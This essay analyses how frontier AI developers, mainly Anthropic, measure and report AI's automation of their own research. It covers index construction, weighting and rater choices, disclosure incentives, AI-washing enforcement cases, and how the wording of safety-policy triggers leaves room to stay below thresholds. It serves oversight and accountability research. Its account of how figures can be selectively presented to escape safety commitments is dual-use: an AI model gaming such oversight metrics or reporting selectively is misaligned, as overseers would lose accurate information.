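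Even if fifteen respondents all said the model did not meet the threshold, their answers would not prove much about a large workforce. If 18% of all staff thought it did, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that a random sample of fifteen included none of them.

METR agreed that the risk from this model was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible accounts of it doing so. METR also faulted the argument. If AI took over all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still set the research direction, progress might speed up dramatically without anyone's job being fully automated.

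### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic's September automation index uses a scale that the research group Epoch AI proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), and does not require staff to estimate a multiple. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks. Its task descriptions are too broad to track AI research, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty finer tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one.

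| Level | Epoch AI's label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, but the work does not change |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
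| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

IT之家 describes how Anthropic applied the scale:

1. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It arranged them into a tree of 542 nodes, which runs from broad areas of work down to 378 narrow types of task.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
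4. A separate Claude model used those findings to assign the levels.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was rated "collaborates" or above, and none was rated fully autonomous. The August percentages imply an average rating between about 3.0 and 3.3 out of five.

An average rating can give a very different impression of progress from the headline figure. If 70% of the work had been at AL3 in February and 30% at AL2, the average would have been 2.7. By August it would have risen by less than 25%, while the share led by AI rose from zero to 26%. Both figures could be accurate, since small improvements can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once.

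### Changing the headline without changing the work

Sampling from written records can bias results towards AI before anyone assigns a rating. Agents log their actions, while two researchers who settle the direction of a project over lunch may write nothing down. Unless the sampling corrects for this, it will probably underrepresent the work that people still control.

The developer then has to decide how much each task counts. The table below describes an invented company with only four types of task.

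| Task | Level | Share of records | Share of staff hours now | Share of staff hours before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | AL4 | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Monitoring training runs | AL3 | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Analysing results | AL3 | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| Choosing what to study | AL2 | 5% | 35% | 15% |

AI leads only the coding here, so the headline figure equals the weight given to coding. That weight is 25% if the four tasks count equally, 60% if they are weighted by records, 15% by current staff hours, and 50% by the hours staff spent before AI. Weighting by current hours understates automation, because people spend less time on a task once AI takes it over. Weighting by records overstates it if agents split their work into many small jobs. Weighting by hours from before AI avoids both biases but leaves out kinds of work that did not exist then.

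Splitting tasks can also change the result. With equal weights, splitting coding into writing, debugging and testing would mean AI led three of six tasks, or 50%. Splitting the choice of what to study into three parts instead would mean it led one of six, or 17%. A developer can prevent this by dividing a task's original weight among its parts. The headline figure then changes only if the parts receive different levels. For example, analysing results might split evenly into making charts at AL4 and drawing conclusions at AL3, which would raise the share led by AI from 25% to 37.5%.

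That last split may be an improvement. Epoch AI divided its own tasks wherever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. But a developer misleads readers if it redraws the task tree between two reports and presents the resulting difference as a trend. If Anthropic's 378 narrow task types all counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them, and reclassifying four would change the headline figure by about one percentage point.

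The line between AL3 and AL4 may be the easiest to move, because it separates "close human direction" from "a high-level ask". If an engineer writes a one-page specification, answers two questions from the agent and approves its work, a rater could defend either level. At least 64% of Anthropic's work is at AL3, so a lenient rater who promoted a quarter of it would raise the AL4 share from 26% to 42%. A strict rater who demoted a quarter of the AL4 work would lower that share to 19.5%.

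Mistakes in both directions would not cancel out. If a rater misplaced 10% of the work at each of these two levels, 2.6 points would move down from AL4 and 6.4 points would move up from AL3, so a true 26% at AL4 would be reported as about 30%. The February result is some evidence against upward errors this large, because a rater that wrongly promoted a tenth of AL3 work would have found more than 1% at AL4 that month if at least a tenth of the work was then at AL3. This check works only if Anthropic used the same rater and the same rules for both months.

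The zero at AL5 also depends on how AL5 is worded. Epoch AI's definition includes tasks with "little" human involvement, while IT之家 describes AL5 as work that needs no human intervention. A task that a person approves with a single click could be AL5 under the first definition and AL4 under the second.

### Claude as investigator and rater

Using Claude makes it practical to rate thousands of tasks and repeat the ratings every month. But two Claude models are not as independent as two outside experts would be. They may make the same mistakes, and if the first misdescribes how staff did a task, the second will rate a false account of it. A model might overstate automation by missing human decisions that left no written record, or understate it by treating routine human approval as close direction.

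Anthropic tested AI labelling in a simpler setting in a study of Claude Code. A model classified sessions from their transcripts, and Anthropic compared the labels with automatic records of whether any code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is good evidence that the label is accurate when the model applies it, but it doesn't show how many coding sessions the model put in other categories.

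There is no equivalent record of whether a person directed a task closely. Anthropic could compare the ratings with rough signs of human control, such as how many messages a person sent during the task, how long the agent ran between them, and how much of its output the person rewrote. If tasks rated AL4 required as many interventions as tasks rated AL3, the ratings would be suspect.

Experienced staff or outside researchers could also rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers. They should report how far their agreement exceeds chance, because most tasks fall into a single level. If two raters each put 65% of tasks at AL3, 26% at AL4 and 9% lower, they would agree about half the time even if they assigned the levels at random. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the raters close, so an 80% agreement rate gives a kappa of only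 about 0.6.

A new version of Claude may also apply the scale differently. When Anthropic changes the rater, it should have the new one rate the old records too, so that readers can tell whether scores changed because the work changed or because the rater did.

### The case for publishing anyway

Anthropic published the index days after Amodei called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company's aim to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" and reports that it detailed its methods so other developers could take the same measurements. Waiting for a perfect index would leave governments and the public with even less information while AI takes over more of the research.

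Anthropic calls the measurements a prototype and acknowledges that comparing developers would require a common method and independent verification. When it released the index, it also said it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Epoch AI calls its ratings on the scale "quite subjective" and invites researchers to correct the task list.

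Publishing early also lets others criticize the method before a law or safety policy depends on the result. Even a badly calibrated index can show a trend if the developer keeps the task list, weights and rater fixed. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come from modest rating errors, although it could come from a change of method.

The index is less suitable for ranking companies or for deciding whether one has crossed a precise limit. For the invented company, the headline figure ranged from 15% to 60% depending only on the weights. Anthropic could narrow that uncertainty by reporting the August result under several sets of weights and releasing a sample of rated tasks with confidential details removed. Embedded evaluators could check the remaining tasks against the original records.

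## Weighing the reasons to report a high figure

Developers release most research automation figures voluntarily. A developer that expects to gain from a high figure has a reason to publish it and to prefer the counting rule that produces it. The gains could come from investors, customers, recruits and policymakers, who all see the same figure.

### What a high figure is worth

In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the company's value the previous December at $183 billion. At this size, a small change in investors' expectations is worth a lot of money. Investors got 6.74% of the company for their $65 billion. If a belief in faster research had raised the company's pre-deal value by 1%, they would have got 6.67%, a difference worth about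 $600 million to existing shareholders. There is no good estimate of how much automation figures affect a valuation, and revenue growth probably matters far more.

Investors have reason to care about these figures because developers have told them to expect automated research, and a rising automation figure suggests that a company is on schedule. Chan and colleagues note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away".

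Attracting customers is one reason to report a high figure, because the leading developers also sell coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code. A company that says AI writes most of its code is also advertising the tool it used. Customers should expect smaller gains than the developer reports, since its engineers know the tool unusually well and may have access to unreleased models.

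The blog rentierdigital argues that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is a product catalogue as well as a warning. One of its examples is a 52-fold speedup that Mythos Preview achieved on a code optimisation benchmark, where a competent engineer takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The criticism is fair about the document's effect, but it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive, because anyone who wanted to warn the public about a capable model would also have to describe what it can do.

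A high figure may attract researchers who want to work where progress is fastest. It could also deter others, such as junior engineers who conclude that a company whose AI writes 90% of the code will soon need fewer engineers. Recruits can often ask friends inside the company whether the claim is true, which makes exaggeration riskier with them than with the public.

The policy motive depends on whether the developer supports a slowdown. Anthropic has called for a coordinated one, and its case looks more urgent if AI is speeding up research a lot. A developer that opposes a slowdown could cite the same figure to argue that pausing would make its country lose the lead. A warning about rapid automation can help Anthropic with both investors and policymakers, so there is less reason to trust it than most companies' warnings about their own products, which people usually find credible because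 they hurt sales.

These are all motives, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI has knowingly inflated a research automation figure. Some of what Anthropic has published is evidence against this. The company cautioned that its own survey result was probably too high, and METR faulted Anthropic's public August risk report for understating the acceleration.

### When silence counts as bad news

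According to one economic argument, figures should be informative even if no law requires developers to publish them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose five developers have true uplifts of 1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x. Each can publish its true figure or stay silent, and each wants to look as fast as possible. Readers know the five values but not which developer has which, so they assume that a silent developer has the average uplift of those still silent.

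| Developers still silent | What readers assume about them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, 2x, 3x, 4x, 5x | 3x | 4x and 5x |
| 1x, 2x, 3x | 2x | 3x |
| 1x, 2x | 1.5x | 2x |
| 1x | 1x | Nobody |

Each time the faster developers publish their figures, readers lower their estimates for the rest, until only the slowest developer has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, readers could assume that any developer that didn't publish had the lowest possible figure.

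Unravelling stops early if some developers have never measured their uplift. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each level from 1x to 5x, and one of each pair hasn't measured. The five that haven't measured average 3x. If the measured developers at 1x and 2x also stay silent, the seven silent developers average about 2.6x. The measured developer at 3x gains by publishing, but those at 1x and 2x are better off staying silent, because readers can't distinguish them from developers that never measured. Developers may also have legitimate reasons for silence, such as commercial secrecy or the privacy of their staff.

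The argument also depends on developers sharing a definition, because the counting rule can greatly change a code share. If one developer publishes 80% under a generous rule and another publishes 60% under a strict one, the second may be using more AI. Readers who know this can't rank the two, so a third developer loses little by publishing no figure.

Without verification, the slowest developer in the table could publish 5x. Readers would then have to discount every figure, so honest developers would gain less from publishing theirs. Penalties for false statements can partly replace verification, but only if someone is likely to discover the lie.

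Finally, readers have to notice what is missing. Most people who see a code share don't know what else a company might track, such as how often AI's errors escape human review, so a developer can publish its code share and omit that rate without most investors thinking to ask. Chan and colleagues found little public data of this kind, and existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas.

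They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some metrics, possibly releasing only industry-wide totals. This would protect commercial secrets and remove most of the publicity value of a high figure. Companies could still have a reason to misreport, because they may prefer to show their regulator a low figure. This also weakens the unravelling argument, which assumes that every developer wants to look fast. If some want to look slow, a developer could stay silent because its figure is high as well as because it is low.

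### Selective reporting on a leaderboard

The clearest evidence that AI developers publish favourable results selectively comes from model rankings. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

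"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena had an unstated policy of letting a few providers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the published score by about 100 points. On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, ignoring ties.

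Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said that Cohere had submitted private versions as part of the study. They also accepted that private testing has legitimate uses and that the problems may have built up gradually as the organisers made concessions to large providers.

A genuine published score could still mislead readers, because they didn't know how many other scores the provider had discarded. The same could happen with research automation figures. Suppose a developer's true uplift is 2x and it surveys staff every month, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3. A single survey gives 2x on average, but the highest of ten averages about 2.46x. If the developer published only the highest, it would overstate its uplift by almost a quarter, even if every survey was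 honest.

This kind of selection is harder to detect in automation figures, because a developer's unpublished surveys stay inside the company, whereas outsiders could analyse Chatbot Arena's records. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every submitted score and allow no withdrawals. A developer could make a similar commitment by announcing its metrics and publication dates in advance. The study by Singh and colleagues is good evidence that large AI companies will select which results to publish when the rules allow it, but nobody has shown that any of them has done so with a research automation figure.

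### Companies accused of overstating their automation

US regulators have punished some companies for "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first such cases against two investment advisers in March 2024. Delphia had advertised that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting successful companies, but it lacked the capabilities it described. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC (2024) announced penalties of $225,000 for Delphia and $175,000 for Global Predictions, and both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

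Two later cases are more relevant because they turned on a reported rate of automation.

| | Presto | Nate |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Voice ordering at drive-through restaurants | An app that completed online purchases |
| Claimed rate | 95% to 99% "automated order completion" at one customer; over 95% "non-intervention" generally | 93% to 97%; "above 99%" for target users |
| Rate the authorities found or alleged | On Presto's own technology, people entered every order, later about 70% | "Essentially zero" automation |
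| Money raised | $49.8 million and $9.5 million | Over $42 million |
| Status | Settled in January 2025 with no fine | Founder denies the criminal charges; civil case paused |

Presto counted an order as automated if no restaurant employee intervened, even when Presto's own workers in the Philippines and India entered the order. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's technology turned speech into text and showed it to these workers, who then typed in every order. Presto reported the 95% to 99% rates at its largest customer, where the system ran on another company's technology. Presto had not adequately disclosed this or independently verified the rates.

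Presto's executives knew the wording could mislead. In January 2023 one of them raised the concern that Presto was quoting a rate above 95% to investors while AI was "doing NONE of the work". The company explained the rates publicly only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In December 2023 it disclosed that even under its own definition, the rate averaged 85% across restaurants using its technology. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC took its poor finances and its cooperation into account.

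This selective scoping was illegal. A research automation figure could mislead in the same way if a developer counted a task as autonomous whenever no researcher intervened, even though contractors corrected the AI's work.

The allegations against Albert Saniger, Nate's founder, are more serious. In February 2020 an investor asked how often a person had to step in. Saniger replied with the rates in the table, which relied on assumptions about the user base and excluded problems such as declined cards. The SEC (2025) alleges that workers were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. In June 2021 an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero", and Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million that month. Saniger also sold about $3 million of his own shares.

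According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a list of potential investors whose orders they should complete quickly. Prosecutors allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that he restricted access to a dashboard showing the true rate and called the data a "trade secret". Such secrecy is a reason to ask for independent access, although an honest AI company may also have trade secrets to protect. Nate failed to raise another round after a news report in June 2022 questioned its use of AI, and shut down in January 2023.

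The zero rate is still an allegation, which no court has decided. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December that Saniger had pleaded not guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes the case as the first over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement, and says a status conference is set for 5 November 2026. The court paused the SEC's parallel civil case in June 2026 at the government's request.

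None of these companies was a frontier AI developer, and their claims were about products rather than research, so the cases don't show how common exaggeration is among companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They do show that investors have put money into companies that misdescribed their automation, and that a precise percentage can be inaccurate. A false figure for research might also go undetected for longer than Nate's did, because customers never see the work it describes.

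### What a prospectus changes

US law against misleading investors applies even before a company goes public, and Nate was private throughout. The standard becomes stricter when a company files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for a public share sale.

| Rule | What it covers | Fault required | Who can bring a civil case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Buying and selling securities, public or private | Knowledge or recklessness | The SEC and investors |
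| Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act | Offering and selling securities, public or private | Negligence | The SEC |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Registration statements | None, for the company itself | Investors who bought the registered shares |

Under Section 11, a company can be liable for a materially false figure that it honestly believed. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated reasonably, which gives them a reason to check the figure. False claims about AI in offering documents have already led to enforcement. Quinn Emanuel describe the case of Kubient, an advertising company whose documents claimed that its AI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that Kubient had analysed no actual data to support this. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case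 and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

Vague statements are much safer for a company. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) describes a suit in which investors in GitLab, a software company, alleged that it had overstated demand for its AI features. The court dismissed the suit, and the article explains that general statements about AI are hard to challenge when they are technically accurate. Investors in Tempus, a medical AI company, dropped a similar suit because they lacked the information to meet the standard for pleading fraud. Outsiders may face the same difficulty with a research automation figure, since the developer holds the records that could disprove it.

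Courts also disagree with companies about what is too vague to be false. In a case over General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, a judge let investors sue over the statement that its cars operated with "the human out of the loop", which investors could reasonably have taken to mean that people had no input. The same court dismissed claims over other statements that the cars were "fully driverless" (Alston & Bird, 2025). In Delaware, a judge ruled that falsely presenting AI as a working product to attract investment can be more than "puffery", the legal term for promotional talk that no one should rely on (Bloomberg Law, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026).

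A developer therefore takes little legal risk by writing that AI "is transforming our research". It takes more risk by writing that AI did 90% of the research last month, because investors who sued could check that claim against the company's records. The risk is intermediate for a number with an undefined unit, such as the "contributions" in Anthropic's filing, because it could be accurate under several counting rules. But an undisclosed definition does not always protect a company. Presto's rates also relied on one, and the SEC still found them misleading because investors would naturally have understood them differently.

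Anthropic gave higher code figures in its securities filing than in its earlier web posts, even though it had more to lose from an exaggeration in the filing. This is modest evidence that its records support the filing's figures, but not that investors will understand what it counted.

Shareholder lawsuits also discourage overstatement more than understatement. Investors usually sue when good news turns out to be false and the share price falls. If two counting rules are equally defensible, a company worried about being sued has a reason to put the lower figure in its prospectus, even if its executives quote the higher one in interviews. Those interviews can still lead to a fraud claim, but investors would have to prove that the speaker knew the figure was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

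## Weighing the reasons to report a low figure

A high figure can also be a disadvantage for a developer. Some AI companies have safety policies that give them new duties once automated research reaches a certain level of capability or speed. Each company usually decides for itself whether it has reached that level, so it may prefer definitions and estimates that keep it just below.

### What crossing a trigger costs

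Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists what the company plans to do once AI has automated its research or dramatically sped it up. Anthropic would log all critical AI-development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff or AI systems. It would fund "moonshot" research into protecting its models from the world's best-equipped attackers. It would test its models' behaviour more systematically, and its own testers would have to outdo all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes at finding ways around its safeguards. This work takes engineers and computing power that could otherwise go into building better models.

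Crossing the trigger also makes outside review harder to avoid. If a risk report covers a model past the trigger and the public version leaves out important information, at least one independent organisation must see a nearly complete version and publish a critique. The reviewers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. Below the trigger, Anthropic can choose whether to invite reviewers, unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, asks for a review.

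Crossing the trigger would not automatically delay development or deployment. Anthropic promises to delay them as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same level. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. If one close rival has poor safeguards, neither promise applies, although Anthropic would still consider pausing.

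A delay could put a developer well behind its competitors. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. It did so for safety reasons unrelated to the research trigger, but the example gives an idea of how long a delay might last. If the whole industry moved at twice its earlier pace, a model held back for four months would fall behind by what used to be eight months of progress.

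A high figure can also draw political attention. When METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Scripps News covered it under the headline *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Lorica wrote that the estimate made it more urgent to decide what regulators should count as AI-driven self-improvement. A company that opposes new rules would want to avoid this attention, but Anthropic has asked for a coordinated slowdown and may welcome some of it.

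Anthropic could also avoid these costs by rewriting the trigger, without changing any figure. Its board has to approve any change, in consultation with the Trust, and the company has to publish it. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the trigger's definition in April and July.

### Words that leave room for judgement

Anthropic considers the trigger met if it determines either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or that there has been a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automated research. Almost every phrase in the acceleration test requires judgement.

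| Wording | What someone has to decide | A reading that keeps the company below |
|---|---|---|
| "observe or expect" | How far to rely on forecasts | Wait until finished models show a doubling |
| "aggregate capabilities" | Which skills and tests make up the total | Give more weight to skills that improve slowly |
| "the rate we'd expect" without significant AI help | How fast people alone would have gone | Assume they would have sped up anyway |
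| "fastest rate of extended progress" | Which earlier period, of at least three model generations, to use | Treat a fast recent period as free of significant AI help |
| "plausible" | How likely it must be that AI is the cause | Ask for strong evidence |
| "substantially attributable" | How much of the doubling AI must explain | Require nearly all of it |
| "likely to lead to even greater acceleration" | Whether the speedup will feed on itself | Treat it as a one-off |

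Some of these words make the trigger easier to reach. "Plausible" is a low standard when read naturally, and "expect" allows Anthropic to act before it has the results. But Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment, and both work for the company that would bear the burden.

A company could truthfully announce that AI had doubled the speed of its algorithmic research and still be well below the trigger, which requires the overall pace of progress to double. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that "effective" computing power rises ninefold. Doubling that pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold rise. If AI speeds up only the algorithms and computing power still triples, the algorithms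 have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. A company whose algorithmic research ran twice as fast would make its algorithms nine times as efficient, for an overall rise of 27-fold, or 1.5 times the normal pace.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Suppose a developer's models gained 10 points on some index in 2024, 14 in 2025, and are now gaining 24 a year. The current pace is 2.4 times the 2024 rate but only 1.7 times the 2025 rate. The 2025 rate counts as a baseline only if AI did not contribute significantly to research that year. A developer that credits its 2025 speedup to hiring and hardware can therefore use the higher baseline, which makes the trigger harder to reach in 2026.

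In July, Anthropic clarified the trigger in a way that narrows it. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, and AI kept it at the earlier pace. AI would then have doubled progress relative to what it would have been without AI, but the company's models would be improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants the trigger to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace may just continue. This reason is sensible, and Anthropic published it in the policy's change log. The revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, but it could have affected that report only if Anthropic's progress without AI would have fallen below its earlier pace.

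OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used similar language. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "high" level of AI self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. One way to reach its "critical" level was to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had a level for AI that had "substantially" accelerated AI progress from "historical" rates. OpenAI's critical level leaves less room for judgement than Google DeepMind's because it specifies a year and a multiple, but someone still has to decide what counts as a generation and how many months are "several".

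### How "not yet" became "met"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. The public version put AI's acceleration of research below twofold and concluded that Anthropic had not reached the trigger. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, which are measures that tend to move before finished models improve. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

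A best guess of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two. If its 95% uncertainty range ran from about 1.5 to 2.6, the chance that the true figure was at least two would be about 45%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. If it privately favoured 1.8, with the same relative uncertainty, the chance would still be about 22%. A reader who saw only "less than a factor of 2" might have assumed a best guess of 1.3 and a negligible chance that the true figure was two or more.

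Anthropic's private admission did not by itself meet the trigger. The policy uses "plausible" for the cause of a doubling, but Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling itself. A company whose best guess is 1.97 can honestly say that it neither observes nor expects a doubling. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the trigger by 15 July, but Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

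Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. In its original filing, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it amended the filing to admit that this had already occurred, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the trigger.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) checks METR's October findings against the two main parts of the definition. Overall progress was about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason it remained so. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This supports the last part of the definition.

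Cotra makes a strong case about the cause but a weaker one about the baseline. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress without significant AI help. If Anthropic's fastest qualifying period was 20% quicker than that average, a twofold acceleration over the average would be 1.67-fold under the policy. METR cautioned that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was. Cotra's conclusion also concerns a later date than the August report, so she could be right about the autumn even if Anthropic was right about July.

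Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic amended its filing again to say it had met the trigger. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't think the model met the trigger, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the amended filing was about where Anthropic's research is heading.

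The August and November statements are harder to reconcile. The policy in force in July already included the words "or expect", so a complete answer in August would have covered forecasts as well as current models. Anthropic may have changed its forecast as new results came in, or it may have started to give forecasts more weight. The filing does not specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic would not let it share.

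### Innocent explanations and their limits

The uncertainty was real, since Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, and METR would not have been surprised by an October figure of either 1.3 or 3. METR's researchers also leaned towards "not crossed" for July, so an honest company could have reached the same answer.

The public report also contained unwelcome news, much of which a company that wanted only to reassure people would have left out. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's admission that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz,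 a former sceptic of such documents, credited Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose.

Commercial secrecy explains some omissions better than others. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Benchmark scores for unreleased models could plausibly help a rival, but how a rival would benefit from learning that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two is much less clear.

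The best evidence against deliberate concealment is that Anthropic gave METR the private report. METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose when Anthropic redacted something, so Anthropic must have known that METR could point out any gap between the private and public versions. METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic's policy also requires it to show the full report to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object to a misleading public version. But METR's correction came almost twelve weeks after the public report, and until then outsiders had only Anthropic's description.

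Anthropic also had little to gain from staying below the trigger in August, because it got an outside review anyway and the promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing. It may have wanted more time before taking on the security work, or to avoid headlines about a crossed threshold shortly before a share sale, but there is no evidence of either motive. The known facts are consistent with selective presentation, since in METR's view the public version understated the acceleration, but they don't establish a false statement or an intent to mislead.

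### Reporting high and low at once

A company can have reasons to report either a high figure or a low one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the share filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Investors who accept that plan want to see automation advance quickly. But the safety policy imposes new duties once automation doubles the pace of progress.

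A company can satisfy both sides by choosing different metrics. Anthropic published or shared all of these figures in 2026:

| Where it appeared | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Public essay, June | 8x | Code merged per person |
| Public risk report, August | Less than 2x | AI's acceleration of research |
| Share filing, October | Over 45x | Code per engineer |
| Staff polls shared with METR, October | About 12x | How much faster staff felt at their own work |

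They could all be accurate. In June Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The staff polls were informal emoji votes on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

Cotra shows how a figure near ten and a figure near two can describe the same research. Like Greenblatt, she treats staff productivity as only one input to progress, so doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the uplift to labour must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more help over time. Cotra roughly estimates that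 staff now need to be about ten times as productive, which is close to the result of the polls.

A developer can also exercise judgement in converting labour uplift to progress. In April, Anthropic's system card implied that doubling progress might require an uplift of around 40x, if its survey measured serial labour uplift. An uplift of 12x, as reported by staff, would be far from the trigger by that standard but would have reached it by Cotra's estimate. A developer could quote the 12x to impress recruits, then use the April conversion to assure a regulator that progress was far from doubling.

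Anthropic sometimes made both kinds of claim to the same audience. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) shows that the August risk report said both that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged production code and that research was moving less than twice as fast as it would without AI. The share filing gave investors the 45-fold figure and, in its amended versions, the warning about the trigger. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that the company had met the trigger, so people who followed only those pages would have learned less about its safety status than prospective shareholders did.

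Securities law may explain why the news appeared in the filing first. A company has little reason to volunteer that it has crossed a safety threshold, but investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out a material risk. A pending share sale can therefore push a developer to announce early that it has crossed a threshold, and also give it a reason to quote its highest productivity figures.

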